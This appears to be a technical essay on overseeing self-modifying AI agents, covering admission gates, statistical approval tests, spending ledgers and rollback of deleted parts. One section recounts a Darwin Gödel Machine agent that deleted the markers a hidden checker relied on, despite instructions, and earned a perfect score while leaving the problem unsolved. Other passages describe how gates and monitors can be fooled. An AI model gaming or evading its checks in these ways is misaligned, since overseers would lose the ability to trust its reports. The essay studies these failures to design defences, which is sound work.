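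Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, prove that under their protocol, the versions of an agent running at any time can't together exceed the original spending grant, whatever changes the agents have made to themselves. Suppose an agent may spend 100 units and then creates two modified versions of itself. If each inherits the same permission, together they can spend 200. The protocol prevents this with a ledger outside the agents, which divides the remaining budget between the new versions and cancels the old version's permission in the same step.

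Zhu and Wang's prototype made the expected decision in all 32 test scenarios, and again when they connected it to an agent whose editing tool the Darwin Gödel Machine had modified. They do not claim that the old and new versions behave alike. The proof assumes that every protected action passes through the ledger's checks, so it would not apply if an agent found a way to spend money without going through those checks.

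## Testing a removal and keeping approval outside the agent

Zhu and Wang keep their ledger outside the agents whose spending it limits. Developers can handle removals similarly with an admission gate, a process outside the agent that decides whether a proposed self-modification becomes permanent. The agent can still find the part, argue for deleting it and write the edit, but it can't install the edit.

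### How a gate handles a removal

Suppose the agent proposes to delete its restore block. A full gate would go through five steps:

1. The agent submits the exact edit, its reason, and a list of whatever it thinks depends on the block.
2. The gate builds the smaller agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with copies of the files and no access to the real ones.
3. It reruns saved tasks on the smaller agent. Some are tasks that the agent once failed. Others are protected cases, which the agent already handles correctly. For this removal, at least one protected case should include an interrupted write.
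4. It compares the results with limits that somebody set before the test, and rejects the edit if any protected case gets worse by more than the limit, however much the edit saves.
5. From time to time, it reruns all the saved tasks on the current version, because changes that are harmless separately may do harm together.

The gate's result depends heavily on which tasks it has saved. Pu and colleagues describe TeSearch, which searches for small sets of tests that are good at detecting deliberate changes to a program. On a coding agent called mini-swe-agent, these tests rejected 59.9% of revisions that changed the agent's behavior, while the tests that came with the agent's code rejected 25.3%. The TeSearch tests also rejected 4.0% of revisions that left its behavior unchanged. They still accepted about 40% of the revisions that changed behavior, though not every such change is harmful.

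### What the Self-Healing Harness found

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, built a gate of this kind and counted what it rejected. Their agent changes its behavior by writing rules for itself, such as "verify the target path before any destructive action", rather than by editing its code or weights. A separate program scores the agent's work after each turn and posts a notice if progress stalls or a score drops well below its earlier peak. The agent reads the notice and writes a rule to prevent the failure. The rule applies provisionally while the gate tests it.

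With the new rule in force, the gate reruns up to three saved sessions that had the same kind of failure, and up to two protected cases. It scores each session from 0 to 1 on several measures, including whether the agent completed the task and called the right tools. If any score in any session falls by 0.05 or more, the gate rejects the rule. Otherwise, it keeps the rule if the score the rule was meant to improve rises by at least 0.05 in at least one failed session.

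When the gate can't rerun a session, or the rerun is inconclusive, it observes the next three sessions instead and keeps the rule if the failure becomes less common. This forward trial has no protected cases, and it is easy to pass. If there is no earlier record, the gate assumes that the failure used to happen in every session, so one clean session out of three is enough. Suppose the failure really happens in half of all sessions. A rule that does nothing would then pass with probability

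1 − 0.5³ ≈ 0.88

Tayebati and colleagues ran the harness with four models on the benchmarks AppWorld (tasks in everyday apps), Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), and τ²-bench (customer-service tasks). In 16 runs, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the gate kept 1,244. It rejected 383 rules because of their rerun results, and 211 of these (55%) had fixed their target failure but harmed a protected case. With one of these rules, the task-completion score fell by 0.60.

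The gate also approved 420 rules based on reruns, bringing the number of rules that fixed their target in a rerun to 631. A third of those did measurable harm elsewhere. An agent that checked only whether a rule fixed the original problem would have kept all 631.

The true share could be higher or lower than a third. The gate reruns at most two protected cases per round and doesn't select them for relevance to the rule, so it must miss some harm. But it also runs each case only once and rejects a rule if a single measure drops by 0.05 in any of up to five sessions, so chance probably explains some of the 211 rejections. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a second test would give the same verdict.

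The other 824 rules, about two-thirds of those kept, passed the weaker forward trial. Rerunning a Terminal-Bench session would require rebuilding its whole environment, so all the Terminal-Bench rules went through forward trials, and the gate rejected none of them. On the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a mix-up over units ended many reruns before the relevant behavior occurred.

The agents' scores were higher with the harness in all 16 comparisons, which would be surprising if it did nothing. But the gains were small, and only two of the 16 confidence intervals exclude zero. In the largest comparison, with 166 AppWorld tasks, the average score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. The harness cost 1.72 times as much as the unmodified agent and took 1.7 to 7 times as long. Tayebati and colleagues did not test a version that kept every rule at once, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the benefit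 came from the gate and how much from the rules. The count of 211 harmful rules doesn't depend on that comparison.

### From added rules to deleted parts

Tayebati and colleagues tested added rules, so applying their results to deletions is an inference. The gate needs only a small change. Because a deletion usually isn't meant to fix a failure, the gate would instead check whether it saves time or money, and use the protected cases to detect any harm.

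The one-in-three figure is much less likely to carry over. An added rule harms working behavior by interfering with it, while a deletion removes something the behavior needs, and there is no reason to expect these two kinds of harm to be equally common.

A gate for deletions would also have to save sessions in which rarely used parts ran. The Self-Healing Harness saves a session only if something in it goes wrong, and then protects whatever scored well in that session. If the restore block recovered a file and the task ended well, the harness would not save the session, even though that session would be the ideal protected case for the block. The gate should also test a removal on saved sessions that used the part in question. If four out of 200 saved sessions used the restore block, two sessions picked at random would include at least one of those four only about 4% of the time.

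Since the restore block has never run, the developers would have to create such a session by interrupting a write on purpose.

### How approved changes add up

In one AppWorld run, which used GPT-5.6 Luna, the harness's advantage over the unmodified agent shrank and then reversed as it accumulated rules that the gate had approved individually. The difference was +0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks, then +0.009, +0.006 and finally −0.016. Over the same period, the average number of active rules rose from 13 to 70, and the text that the model read each turn grew from 1.5 to 2.5 times the unmodified agent's.

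Tayebati and colleagues suggest that the growing set of rules competed for the model's attention or that some rules conflicted, but they can't tell which from their data. Luna's trend could also be due to chance. They report trends for five runs, three of which improved over time. Even if nothing were changing, at least one of the five would show a trend as strong as Luna's (*p* = 0.02) about 10% of the time. Another AppWorld run grew from 10 rules to 47 and kept its advantage throughout.

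To guard against this, the harness reruns every saved session with all the active rules in force. This check could easily have missed Luna's decline, because the only saved sessions are ones in which something once went wrong. It also looks for a drop of at least 0.05 in a single session, whereas Luna lost an average of 0.033 across many tasks. And the agent may not look up the same rules in a rerun as it did during the original task.

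Deleting some of the 70 rules might have helped Luna, but small losses from successive deletions can add up. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on this problem in medical prediction software, where it is called "bio-creep".

A gate can catch a slow decline by comparing each new version with a fixed older version as well as with the current one. The Self-Healing Harness compares new versions with an older one on its saved sessions, because it keeps each session's score from when it first saved that session.

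### A budget for mistakes

Even if the changes don't affect each other, a gate that is usually right will eventually approve a harmful one. Suppose an agent gets 20 independent approvals, each with a 5% chance of admitting harm. The chance that at least one is harmful is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. After 60 approvals, it is 95%.

Wu and colleagues simulated a simple case in which a program adjusts one of its own settings over 40 rounds. The program adopted any change that looked better on eight tasks. In 76.5% of 2,000 runs, it adopted at least one change that brought no improvement.

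Their Statistical Gödel Machine replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test, and sets a single limit δ on the chance of ever approving a change that isn't an improvement. Each test uses up part of that limit. In one version, the error allowed on test number *k* is

α*ₖ* = δ / (*k*(*k* + 1))

With δ = 5%, the first test may be wrong 2.5% of the time, the second 0.83%, and the twentieth 0.012%. These error rates never add up to more than 5%, however many tests there are. The tests don't need to be independent for the guarantee to hold, but each must be valid on its own, and the measure of performance must stay the same.

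The tests need many tasks, though, and later tests need more. Wu and colleagues give a formula for how many tasks are enough for a simple test. By that formula, comparing the two versions on about 2,000 tasks in the first test, or about 3,700 in the twentieth, gives the gate an 80% chance of approving a change that raises the score by 10 points. More efficient tests may need fewer tasks.

The gate also has to count failed attempts against its error allowance. Wu and colleagues require it to set aside the allowance before any results are in, and to continue the count after a restart. Otherwise, an agent could keep resubmitting the same harmful deletion until it passed by luck. If each attempt had a 5% chance of passing, the deletion would have a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

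This method doesn't suit deletions well, because it requires evidence that a change makes the agent better. If a deletion has no effect on performance, approving it counts as a mistake. Developers could include running costs in the measure of performance, but then a large enough saving could make up for a loss of accuracy, as in Robeyns and colleagues' formula.

For deletions, it is better to test whether any loss is smaller than a stated tolerance. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) introduces a gate called TRUST that does this. It keeps a running measure of evidence that starts at 1. The measure rises when the new version does better on a task than the tolerance requires, and falls when it does worse. The gate approves the change once the measure reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted error.

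With a tolerance of 5 points and α = 0.05, the measure has to reach 20. An identical result from both versions multiplies it by at most 1/0.95, so a deletion that changes nothing needs at least

ln 20 / ln(1/0.95) ≈ 58.4

tasks, or 59. With a tolerance of 1 point, it needs 299. This is the same arithmetic that applies to a run of clean tests after an ablation.

TRUST limits the expected share of approved changes that exceed the tolerance. Its developers compared it with a gate that accepts any change with a higher score, using two models and three benchmarks of reading and programming tasks. On average, 45.59% of the simpler gate's approved changes left the agent no better or made it worse, compared with 2.78% of TRUST's. TRUST also produced the larger overall gain.

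The guarantee needs a correction for tasks that the gate uses more than once, because the agent's later proposals may be fitted to those tasks. TRUST requires stronger evidence from a reused task, but the guarantee holds only if TRUST's designers set that requirement high enough.

TRUST's limit also allows some mistakes. If 5% of 40 approved deletions were harmful, the agent would have lost two parts it needed. That may be acceptable for prompt text but not for a password filter, where it makes more sense to limit the chance of any mistake. Neither method can detect the loss of a part that the test tasks never use.

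### The Darwin Gödel Machine's deleted markers

These guarantees assume that the agent can't alter the test. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget in a protected layer that changes to the agent can't affect. But an agent can defeat a test that it can't edit, as the side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine shows.

Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 150 rounds to see whether it could fix a problem with invented tool use. When the record of the agent's earlier work grew very long, the model behind the agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote a command and a plausible result as ordinary text, for example that all the tests had passed, without running anything.

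The agent's code added special markers to the record whenever it used a tool. A checking function then searched the model's own text for these markers, which would show that the model had imitated a tool call without making one. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. It could earn up to one point for avoiding invented calls and, once it had done that, up to one more for using real tools every time it called the model.

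Agent 114 got the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. In the second, it deleted the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to change them, and recorded the same information in a different format. This left the problem of invented tool use unsolved, but the checking function found nothing because the model no longer had any markers to copy. Agent 96 scored lower, at 1.67, but had made real progress. Its line of agents improved the records of tool use and tried removing invented results from the model's text.

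The edit that produced agent 114 looks like routine tidying. A comment in the new code reads "Use structured format instead of text markers". Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking function, which depended on the markers, from the agent. If the agent had searched for code that used the markers, it could have concluded that they were redundant.

It isn't clear whether the agent was trying to cheat. Either way, the Darwin Gödel Machine would tend to build further agents on the one with no markers, because it favors high scorers when it chooses parents.

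Zhang and colleagues report that agents exploited the scoring more often when they could see the checking functions, but give no rates. Hiding the checks therefore seems to help, though it did not prevent this case and may have made the markers look less important.

The checking function was outside the agent's control, but the agent's own code produced the evidence that the function examined. A gate should therefore collect its evidence independently of the agent. For example, the sandbox that runs the agent's commands could keep its own log of them, so that edits to the agent would not affect the log.

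An agent that judges its own changes can also go wrong without tampering with anything. Pu and colleagues cite experiments in which model-written code reviews became more favorable while the code got worse. In other experiments, a model that set tasks and a model that solved them increasingly agreed on wrong answers.

### Exo and Ouroboros

Two systems from 2026 let an agent rewrite most of its harness while keeping some control over installation outside the agent. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness into two layers. The agent can edit the first, which contains its tools, its prompts and the code that selects the model's input. The second is protected. It stores the agent's history and credentials, and contains a program called the guardian. The agent can write a new version of itself at any time, but only the guardian can activate it.

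Krentsel and colleagues show that if the first version has a property and the guardian's check establishes it for each new version, then every version the guardian installs will have it too. But by default, the guardian checks only that the new version builds. An agent that had lost its restore block, or that no longer blanked out passwords in its logs, would pass. Krentsel and colleagues leave stronger checks to future work, such as a review by a language model, a trial in a copy of the environment, or human approval.

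Their experiments measure the benefits of self-editing, not how well the guardian works. The self-editing agent passed 96.9% of new AppWorld tasks, the same as a version that couldn't edit itself, and cost 61% less. In a computer game, it changed its harness to show the model summaries of only the last four turns. This change resembles the cuts that harmed GPT-5.6 Luna, but Exo's protected layer kept the full history, and the agent had stored its older strategy in memory.

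The computer's permissions have to enforce the separation. Exo's development configuration leaves much of the system writable, so it doesn't provide this protection.

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of the same name that relies more on review. The agent edits its own core code under a written constitution, and it can't delete or demote the constitution's first five principles. One principle is that operators keep the authority to shut the agent down, replace it or restore an earlier version. Another requires several language models to review each self-modification.

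The reviewers judge each edit against the constitution, and an edit can't get a clean pass if too few reviewers take part. The system records a fingerprint of the edit before the review and checks it afterwards, so the agent can't swap in a different edit. The spending cap and the emergency stop operate outside the agent.

The longest-running public copy, called Hope, had been operating for 161 days by August 2026 and had submitted 1,522 edits to itself for review. In the recent period the reviewers blocked 63.5%, so the review is clearly more than a formality. But Razzhigaev and colleagues don't report how many of the blocked edits were harmful or how many harmful edits passed, and they don't compare Hope with an agent that worked without review.

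Using several reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 20% of harmful deletions. All three will miss 0.8% of them if their mistakes are independent, but 20% if they have the same blind spots. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers may also share blind spots with the agent.

Deletions are especially hard to review from the edit alone, because the damage is usually in code that the edit doesn't touch. Ouroboros can also review the whole repository, but its owner can choose a cheaper mode that skips this. Deletions should probably always get the wider review. The constitution's principle of minimalism, which is not one of the five protected principles, requires a reason to keep every module and so encourages the agent to delete things.

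An incident in Hope's history is a good argument for keeping idle code. The deletion of nearly all its uncommitted files triggered a rescue mechanism written earlier. Until then, the mechanism might have looked unnecessary in a usage log.

These approaches make different assumptions about the agent, and each would let some harmful deletions through.

| Approach | What it assumes about the agent | Harmful deletion it could miss |
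|---|---|---|
| Hidden checks | It can't find the checks or infer them from its scores | One that removes the evidence the checks use |
| Self-Healing Harness | It isn't trying to get around the gate | One that affects no saved session |
| Exo's default guardian | It can't write to the protected layer, whatever its motives | Any that still builds |
| Ouroboros's review | It can't change the review settings or mislead all the reviewers | One whose effects all the reviewers overlook |

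Exo's assumption is the easiest to enforce because it concerns permissions rather than motives, but its default check is the weakest. The Self-Healing Harness tests behavior more thoroughly, but Tayebati and colleagues state that it offers no defense against an agent that manipulates the evaluator or stores its changes somewhere else. Developers could combine the two by having a guardian like Exo's run protected cases and send deletions for a wider review.

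The developers would also have to protect the saved cases from deletion. Each one costs money to rerun, and a case that has never failed can look as redundant as the restore block. If the agent could delete the case with the interrupted write, its later proposal to delete the block might pass every remaining test. Krentsel and colleagues suggest letting the agent propose new tests while someone else authorizes any change to the approval criteria. Under that rule, the agent could add a protected case but would need someone else's approval to remove one.

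## Undoing a removal

Suppose a gate approves the deletion of the restore block, and three weeks later a power failure leaves a file half written. If the developers keep old versions of the code, they can easily get the block's thirty lines back. But the rest of the agent has changed since the deletion, so the block may no longer work.

### Why restoring the file may not restore the agent

Restoring a deleted block's code may not be enough to make it work again. The block needs saved copies of files, and after the deletion the agent may have turned off the setting that makes those copies, because nothing used them. It may also have recorded in its notes that the harness can't recover from interrupted writes, or registered a different tool under the block's old name. The running process keeps using the code it loaded at startup, so the restored block does nothing until somebody restarts the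 agent.

Checkpoint tools save an agent's state so that it can return to an earlier point, but most save only part of that state. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve of these tools and describes five in detail.

| Tool | What it restores | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results and pending steps | Project files and running processes |
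| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs and the agents' memory | Project files and running processes |
| Hermes | Project files and the latest turn of the conversation | Earlier conversation and running processes |
| Cline | Project files, task history or both | Running processes |
| E2B | The sandbox's files, memory and running processes | Outside services |

Any of these tools can restore exactly what it saved and still leave the agent in a state it was never in before. Suppose an agent repairs a file, tests it and notes that it passed. If someone using Cline then restores the old file but keeps the task history, the agent still has the note that the file passed, even though the file is now the unrepaired version.

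By default, Hermes also keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project and leaves out files larger than 10 MB. A busy agent could replace all 20 within a day, long before it learned from the power failure that it needed the restore block.

### Code, stored state and environment

Exo can roll back an agent's code, stored state and working environment separately. Krentsel and colleagues designed it this way partly so an agent could return to earlier code without losing the record of what it had tried.

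Rolling back the code restores an earlier version of the editable harness, which the guardian then activates. In the example, this brings back the thirty lines. Exo also keeps earlier versions of stored state, which includes the agent's memory and task results, so an operator can undo the note about interrupted writes. Restoring a snapshot of the environment, the sandbox in which the agent works, could bring back an undamaged copy of the file.

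To preserve three weeks of useful work, an operator who needs only the restore block can roll back the code and leave everything else alone. But this can create the same mismatches as in Cline, so the operator also has to check which settings and notes changed because of the deletion. *AgentRewind* (2026) reduces this risk by restoring an agent's context and environment together from one checkpoint. The agent then continues from that point, so it has to redo any later work that is still needed.

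A snapshot may also be incomplete. Krentsel and colleagues note that snapshots of Docker images, a common kind of sandbox, omit the memory of running processes and any source code in folders that the sandbox shares with the host computer. If the harness is in such a folder, restoring the snapshot won't bring back the deleted block.

### What no rollback can reverse

If an agent deletes the step that blanks out passwords in its logs, restoring the step protects only future entries. The developers can erase the old logs, but anyone who has read them still knows the passwords, so the developers have to change the passwords too. Similarly, an agent can't unsend a message or take back a payment. It can at best send a correction or ask for a refund.

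A rollback can lead an agent to repeat an action that can't be undone. If an agent returns to a point just before it made a payment, it won't remember paying and may pay again. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, the second request usually differs slightly from the first, so the payment service treats it as new. In an *ACRFence* (2026) experiment, agents repeated an irreversible action in all ten trials that restored a checkpoint and in none of the ten trials without checkpoints.

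The remedy in *Always-On Agents* is to record irreversible actions where a rollback can't erase them, then return the recorded result after a rollback instead of acting again. Few systems do this, since only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any way to roll back.

### Recording what a change destroys

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied whether language models can make reversible changes to a harness. Each change comes with two small programs. One records information beforehand, and the other uses that record to undo the change.

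The paper's simplest example raises a timeout from 30 seconds to 60. Afterwards, the settings contain only the new value, so the agent can't work out the old one from them. It could write a recovery program that always sets the timeout to 30, but that would be wrong if the same change later ran on a harness that started with a different value or no timeout setting.

| Timeout before the change | After the change | Result of always restoring 30 | Result of using the record |
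|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 30 (correct) | 30 |
| 10 | 60 | 30 (wrong) | 10 |
| No such setting | 60 | 30 (wrong) | The setting is gone again |

The last row shows why the record needs to include whether the setting existed as well as its value. If the setting didn't exist, the program was using a default, and any number left in the settings would override that default.

The same reasoning applies to the weight edit from Fan and colleagues' session, which replaces a matrix *W* with *W*′ = *W* − α*uu*ᵀ*W*. If α is below 1, the agent can undo the edit from *u* and α alone:

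*W* = *W*′ + (α / (1 − α)) *uu*ᵀ*W*′

With α = 0.3, the multiplier is 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.43. With α = 1, the agent would have to divide by zero, because the edit has erased everything along *u*. To undo that edit, it needs to have saved the row *u*ᵀ*W* beforehand, and can then calculate *W* = *W*′ + *u*(*u*ᵀ*W*). For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, saving *u* and this row takes 8,192 numbers, while saving the whole matrix takes about 16.8 million. Rounding makes the restored matrix slightly inexact, so an agent with enough storage should save the whole matrix instead.

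For parts that run in sequence, the record also has to include their positions. If an agent deletes its password filter and later restores it to a position after the step that writes the log, the passwords will already be in the log when the filter runs.

### The test across varied states

To check a recovery program, EvoUndo takes a harness in some starting state, makes the record, applies the change, runs the program and compares the result with the starting state. The comparison ignores details such as file timestamps. EvoUndo also tracks the change's effects itself, so a model can't make recovery look easier by leaving an effect off its list. In a separate check, this tracking caught all 300 incomplete lists.

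The recovery program must first succeed in all ten development states, where the model receives feedback. It must then succeed in at least 19 of the 20 states in each of two hidden sets. One set varies ordinary details, such as whether a tool already exists. The other has less familiar structures, such as nested settings or an extra step at the start of a sequence.

The number 19 comes from an approximate lower limit on the true success rate. If *r* is the share of successes, the rule requires

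*r* − 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*) / 20) ≥ 0.85

For 19 successes the left-hand side is 0.854, and for 18 it is 0.769. The formula is crude with so few states. For 20 successes it gives a limit of 1, which would mean the program could never fail. Calculating the chance of a lucky pass directly is more informative. A recovery program that works in 90% of states has a 39% chance of passing one hidden set, and about a 5% chance of passing both sets and all ten development states. But the model gets up to four attempts and receives summary scores from the hidden sets, which makes a lucky pass more likely.

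In a later experiment on 300 new tasks, Sah and colleagues used a completely hidden final test with 100 states. When the development set had only two states, 16.8% of the programs that passed it failed the final test. This fell to 6.0% with ten varied states and to zero with 20. With ten similar states it was 11.6%, so variety mattered too. But the strictest version also rejected 47 recovery programs that would have passed the final test.

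### Why useful changes failed the test

In the main experiment, a language model wrote one change for each of 600 tasks. Of these changes, 478 improved the harness's capability. Of those 478, 281 passed the recovery test and 197 failed it, so about two in five of the useful changes were not reliably reversible.

| What the task changed | Useful changes | Failed the recovery test |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | 96 | 0 |
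| Tools | 85 | 47 |
| Middleware (steps that run in sequence) | 76 | 75 |
| Event listeners (code that waits for an event) | 100 | 9 |
| Files and connections | 61 | 35 |
| Several of these at once | 60 | 31 |

The timeout is a setting, and settings were the only group with no failures, so this example makes undoing a removal look easier than it usually was. An agent that tested its recovery method only on settings would learn little about whether the method works on the rest of its harness.

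Sah and colleagues then asked a model to repair the 197 failures. They tried four kinds of feedback, from a simple failure message to explicit hints, and none led to a successful repair in four attempts. Starting from scratch succeeded for six. The same kinds of feedback had repaired at least 84% of 120 recovery programs that the researchers had deliberately broken, so success on artificial faults was a poor guide to success on real ones.

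An oracle was used to test how many of the 197 changes were reversible at all. It is an ordinary program with full access to each change and the earlier state, and it builds a recovery program by fixed rules. With the original recovery language, which covers settings, prompts, tools and the routing of requests, the oracle undid 48 of the changes. A richer version of the language added operations for sequences, listeners, files and connections, and for undoing several changes in reverse order. With that version, the oracle undid 191. It failed on the other six because of gaps in its rules, so those changes may still be reversible.

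The researchers separated two causes of failure. For 143 changes, the original language had no suitable operations, so better feedback couldn't help. For the other 48, the language had the operations needed, but the model didn't know exactly what its recovery program had left wrong. They tested this by giving gpt-oss-120b, an open model, either language and either general or detailed feedback.

| Language and feedback | Recovered of the 48 | Recovered of the 143 |
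|---|---|---|
| Original, general | 0 | 0 |
| Original, detailed | 38 | 0 |
| Richer, general | 38 | 142 |
| Richer, detailed | 34 | 133 |

The evidence for missing operations as a cause is very strong. The second cause is less clear, because the richer language rescued 38 of the 48 changes even with general feedback. Detailed feedback seems to be one way to help with those changes, but not the only one. In the richer language, detailed feedback did slightly worse than general feedback, though this did not happen with a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B. With general feedback, Qwen3.8-27B recovered only 18 of 48 changes that needed the richer language, so having suitable operations doesn't guarantee that a model will use them correctly.

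### The limits of EvoUndo

In the researchers' own comparison, EvoUndo did worse than simply saving the old values of whatever a change touched and restoring them later. They made two changes, then tried to undo only the first. When the changes affected different parts, the simpler method worked in all 300 tasks and EvoUndo in 243. When both changes affected the same part, such as two steps in one sequence, the simpler method worked in 159 tasks and EvoUndo in 131. EvoUndo never succeeded where the simpler method failed. Restoring a snapshot of the whole harness always failed because it also erased the second change.

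An agent that wants to delete thirty lines should therefore save those lines and their exact position rather than ask a model how to recreate them. Recovery programs might be more useful for things the agent can't save directly, such as a live network connection, but Sah and colleagues did not show an advantage in those cases.

The experiment also covers only a model of a harness, which has a fixed list of things that can change and leaves out outside services and processes that the harness doesn't manage. EvoUndo compares only the final state, so it would not detect an email that a recovery program sent along the way. Its changes set values or add parts, and none of its basic operations deletes a part, so applying the results to removals is an inference.

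Keeping records carries its own risk, because old settings and prompts may contain secrets. Sah and colleagues recommend encrypting the records, restricting access and deleting them after a fixed time. That time has to be long enough that a rare fault would probably appear before the records are deleted.

### Disabling a part before deleting it

These results suggest a cautious order for removing a part:

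1. **Record.** The agent saves the part, its position, related settings, prompts that mention it, and the versions of the harness and model. It then tests the recovery on copies in several starting states.
2. **Disable.** It puts the part behind a switch and turns it off, but leaves the code in place.
3. **Watch.** An outside process looks for harm under normal use and under deliberately created faults.
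4. **Delete.** The agent removes the part, every copy of it, the switch and any references to it.
5. **Keep the old version.** The developers store a version that still runs, and retest it when the model or the format of stored data changes.

Disabling makes the removal cheap to reverse, which also affects how much evidence the agent needs before trying it. A good switch turns off what the part does but keeps counting how often the part would have acted:

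```
if write_was_interrupted(file):
    log("restore block needed")
    if RESTORE_ENABLED:
        restore(file)
```

While the switch is off, a single log entry is enough to show that the agent still needs the block, even if nobody has noticed the damaged file. The saved copies should stay in place during this period so that someone can repair the file by hand. The outside process should also interrupt some writes on purpose.

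Turning a part off with a switch doesn't reproduce every effect of deleting it. For example, deleting a check removes the warning about negative numbers that an agent could still read in the code if the check were only disabled. Conversely, a partner that cooperates only with an exact copy of its own program will stop cooperating as soon as the switch changes the agent's text. Old switches are also dangerous, as Knight Capital found when it reused one, so an agent that deletes a part must also delete its switch and never reuse the switch's name.

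### What should trigger restoration

The developers should choose the triggers before the agent disables the part, because afterwards the agent may find reasons to explain away a bad result. For the restore block, the outside process could turn the block back on if

- a write is interrupted and the agent doesn't recover the file
- a protected case gets worse by more than the permitted limit
- timeouts or running costs rise above a set level
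- the agent fails to start or stops responding.

A single leaked password or lost file should be enough, because waiting for a statistically clear pattern means accepting more of them. For ordinary scores, the process should confirm the drop first. If each of 50 protected cases has a 2% chance of failing by bad luck, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

so a rule that restored the part after any failure would usually do so for no reason. The process can rerun the failed case several times with both versions and restore the part if only the smaller version keeps failing. These can be the same protected cases that the gate used to approve the removal.

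### When the changed agent can't repair itself

Something other than the agent should also be able to restore the part. A bad deletion may stop the agent from starting, and then it can't run its own repair code. Krentsel and colleagues call this "fate-sharing", because one faulty edit can disable both the agent and its repair logic. They also point out that a complete history doesn't help if the new version hangs. Something with independent authority has to stop it and start a fallback.

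After a removal, an agent may still run but be unable to detect the damage. If it has deleted the code that detects interrupted writes, its reports will show none. If it has pruned its language model, it may misread a clear drop in its test results. The process that restores the old version should therefore run outside the agent, with its own copy of that version, its own tests and permission to stop the agent. For example, the agent could send this process a signal every minute, and the process could start the old version after three missed signals. Because an agent can keep sending signals while doing bad work, the process also has to run protected test cases from time to time.

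Restoring the old version may bring back an agent that is about to propose the same deletion. Before going back, the agent in *AgentRewind* writes a summary of what failed, and the system adds it to the restored context. Exo's permanent history can serve the same purpose if the harness shows the relevant part to the model.

### Permissions after a rollback

An old version may come back with permissions that it should no longer have. Suppose version 1 is allowed to spend 100 units and spends 90 before version 2 replaces it. If an operator restores version 1 from a complete copy, that copy may still list a budget of 100. It may also contain the password to an email account that the operator no longer lets the agent use.

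Zhu and Wang prevent this by separating a version's code from its permissions. In their protocol, a restored version 1 counts as a new version, say version 3, even if its code is identical to the original. It needs fresh approval and can't reuse version 1's approval records. Its budget comes from what version 2 has left, so the total stays within the grant:

90 units already spent + 10 units left = 100

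In one of their tests, a new version could use only the last 10 units, and the ledger refused anything more.

Withdrawn permissions work similarly. A checkpoint outside the agent looks up the current permissions before each protected action, so an old password stored in the agent's files isn't enough to authorize it. If the operator revokes a version's permission, the checkpoint also refuses every later version whose permission derives from it. Even a copy that was offline during the revocation is refused, because it must pass the same check before any protected action.

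The old and new versions may also run at the same time. If the system activates the new version before stopping the old one, a crash between these steps leaves two agents able to spend the same money. In the opposite order, a crash could leave no active agent. Zhu and Wang's ledger makes both changes in one step. They interrupted this step at 16 points, and each time the system recovered with exactly one active version, the old one in 12 cases and the new one in four.

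These rules make it harder to restore a deleted part. Suppose an agent deletes its payment tool, and its new version gives up the permission to make payments. Under the protocol, a rollback can pass on only permissions that the current version still has, so the agent couldn't use the restored tool until someone outside it granted the permission again. That is sensible for payments, but it could delay recovery in an emergency. Developers could let the fallback version start at once with permission only to read and repair files, and approve other permissions later.

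The protocol controls future actions and can't recover money the agent has already spent. Zhu and Wang's prototype also doesn't authenticate the senders of requests, so a real deployment would need a way to stop an old version from posing as the current one.

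## Weighing the saving against the risk

A rollback reduces the harm from a mistaken deletion, but it takes work to prepare and can't undo everything. The agent still has to decide whether the deletion saves enough to be worth the risk.

### The decision rule

Let *s* be the amount that removing a part saves on each task, and *L* the loss if its absence causes a failure. Let *q* be the highest chance of such a failure per task that the evidence can't rule out. The agent should remove the part only if

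*s* > *q* × *L*

The rule uses an upper bound because after a run of clean tests the observed failure rate is zero, which would justify deleting almost anything. After *n* clean tests the bound is about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so the agent needs

*n* > 3*L* / *s*

If the agent can prove that both versions behave the same, *q* is zero as long as the proof's assumptions hold, so any saving justifies removing the part.

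Suppose a block in the agent's prompt reminds the model to shut down any cloud servers it has rented. Reading the block costs $0.01 per task. Without it, the model might leave a server running for a month, which would cost $1,000. If an outside process checks for idle servers every few hours and restores the block after a failure, the loss is $5. Each test costs $0.50.

| | No monitoring | Monitoring and rollback |
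|---|---|---|
| Loss per failure | $1,000 | $5 |
| Break-even failure rate | 1 in 100,000 tasks | 1 in 500 tasks |
| Clean tests needed | About 300,000 | About 1,500 |
| Cost of the tests | $150,000 | $750 |
| Tasks needed to recover that cost | 15 million | 75,000 |

At 1,000 tasks a day, the saving would pay for the tests in 75 days with monitoring and in about 41 years without it.

If monitoring costs $0.004 per task, the net saving falls to $0.006 and the agent needs 2,500 clean tests. Any failure the monitor misses can also cost more than $5. A monitor that misses one forgotten server in 100 raises the average loss per failure to about $15, which triples the number of tests needed.

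### What the rule assumes

Above all, the rule assumes that the tests resemble the agent's future tasks. Suppose the model rents servers in a tenth of the test tasks but in half of its later tasks. Forgotten servers could then be five times as common as the tests suggest, and the agent would need 7,500 clean tests instead of 1,500.

The 1,500 tests are enough only if they would reveal any failure and none of them fails. If they catch only half of the forgotten servers, the agent needs twice as many tests. A single failure raises the bound from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the agent needs roughly 2,400 tests instead of 1,500.

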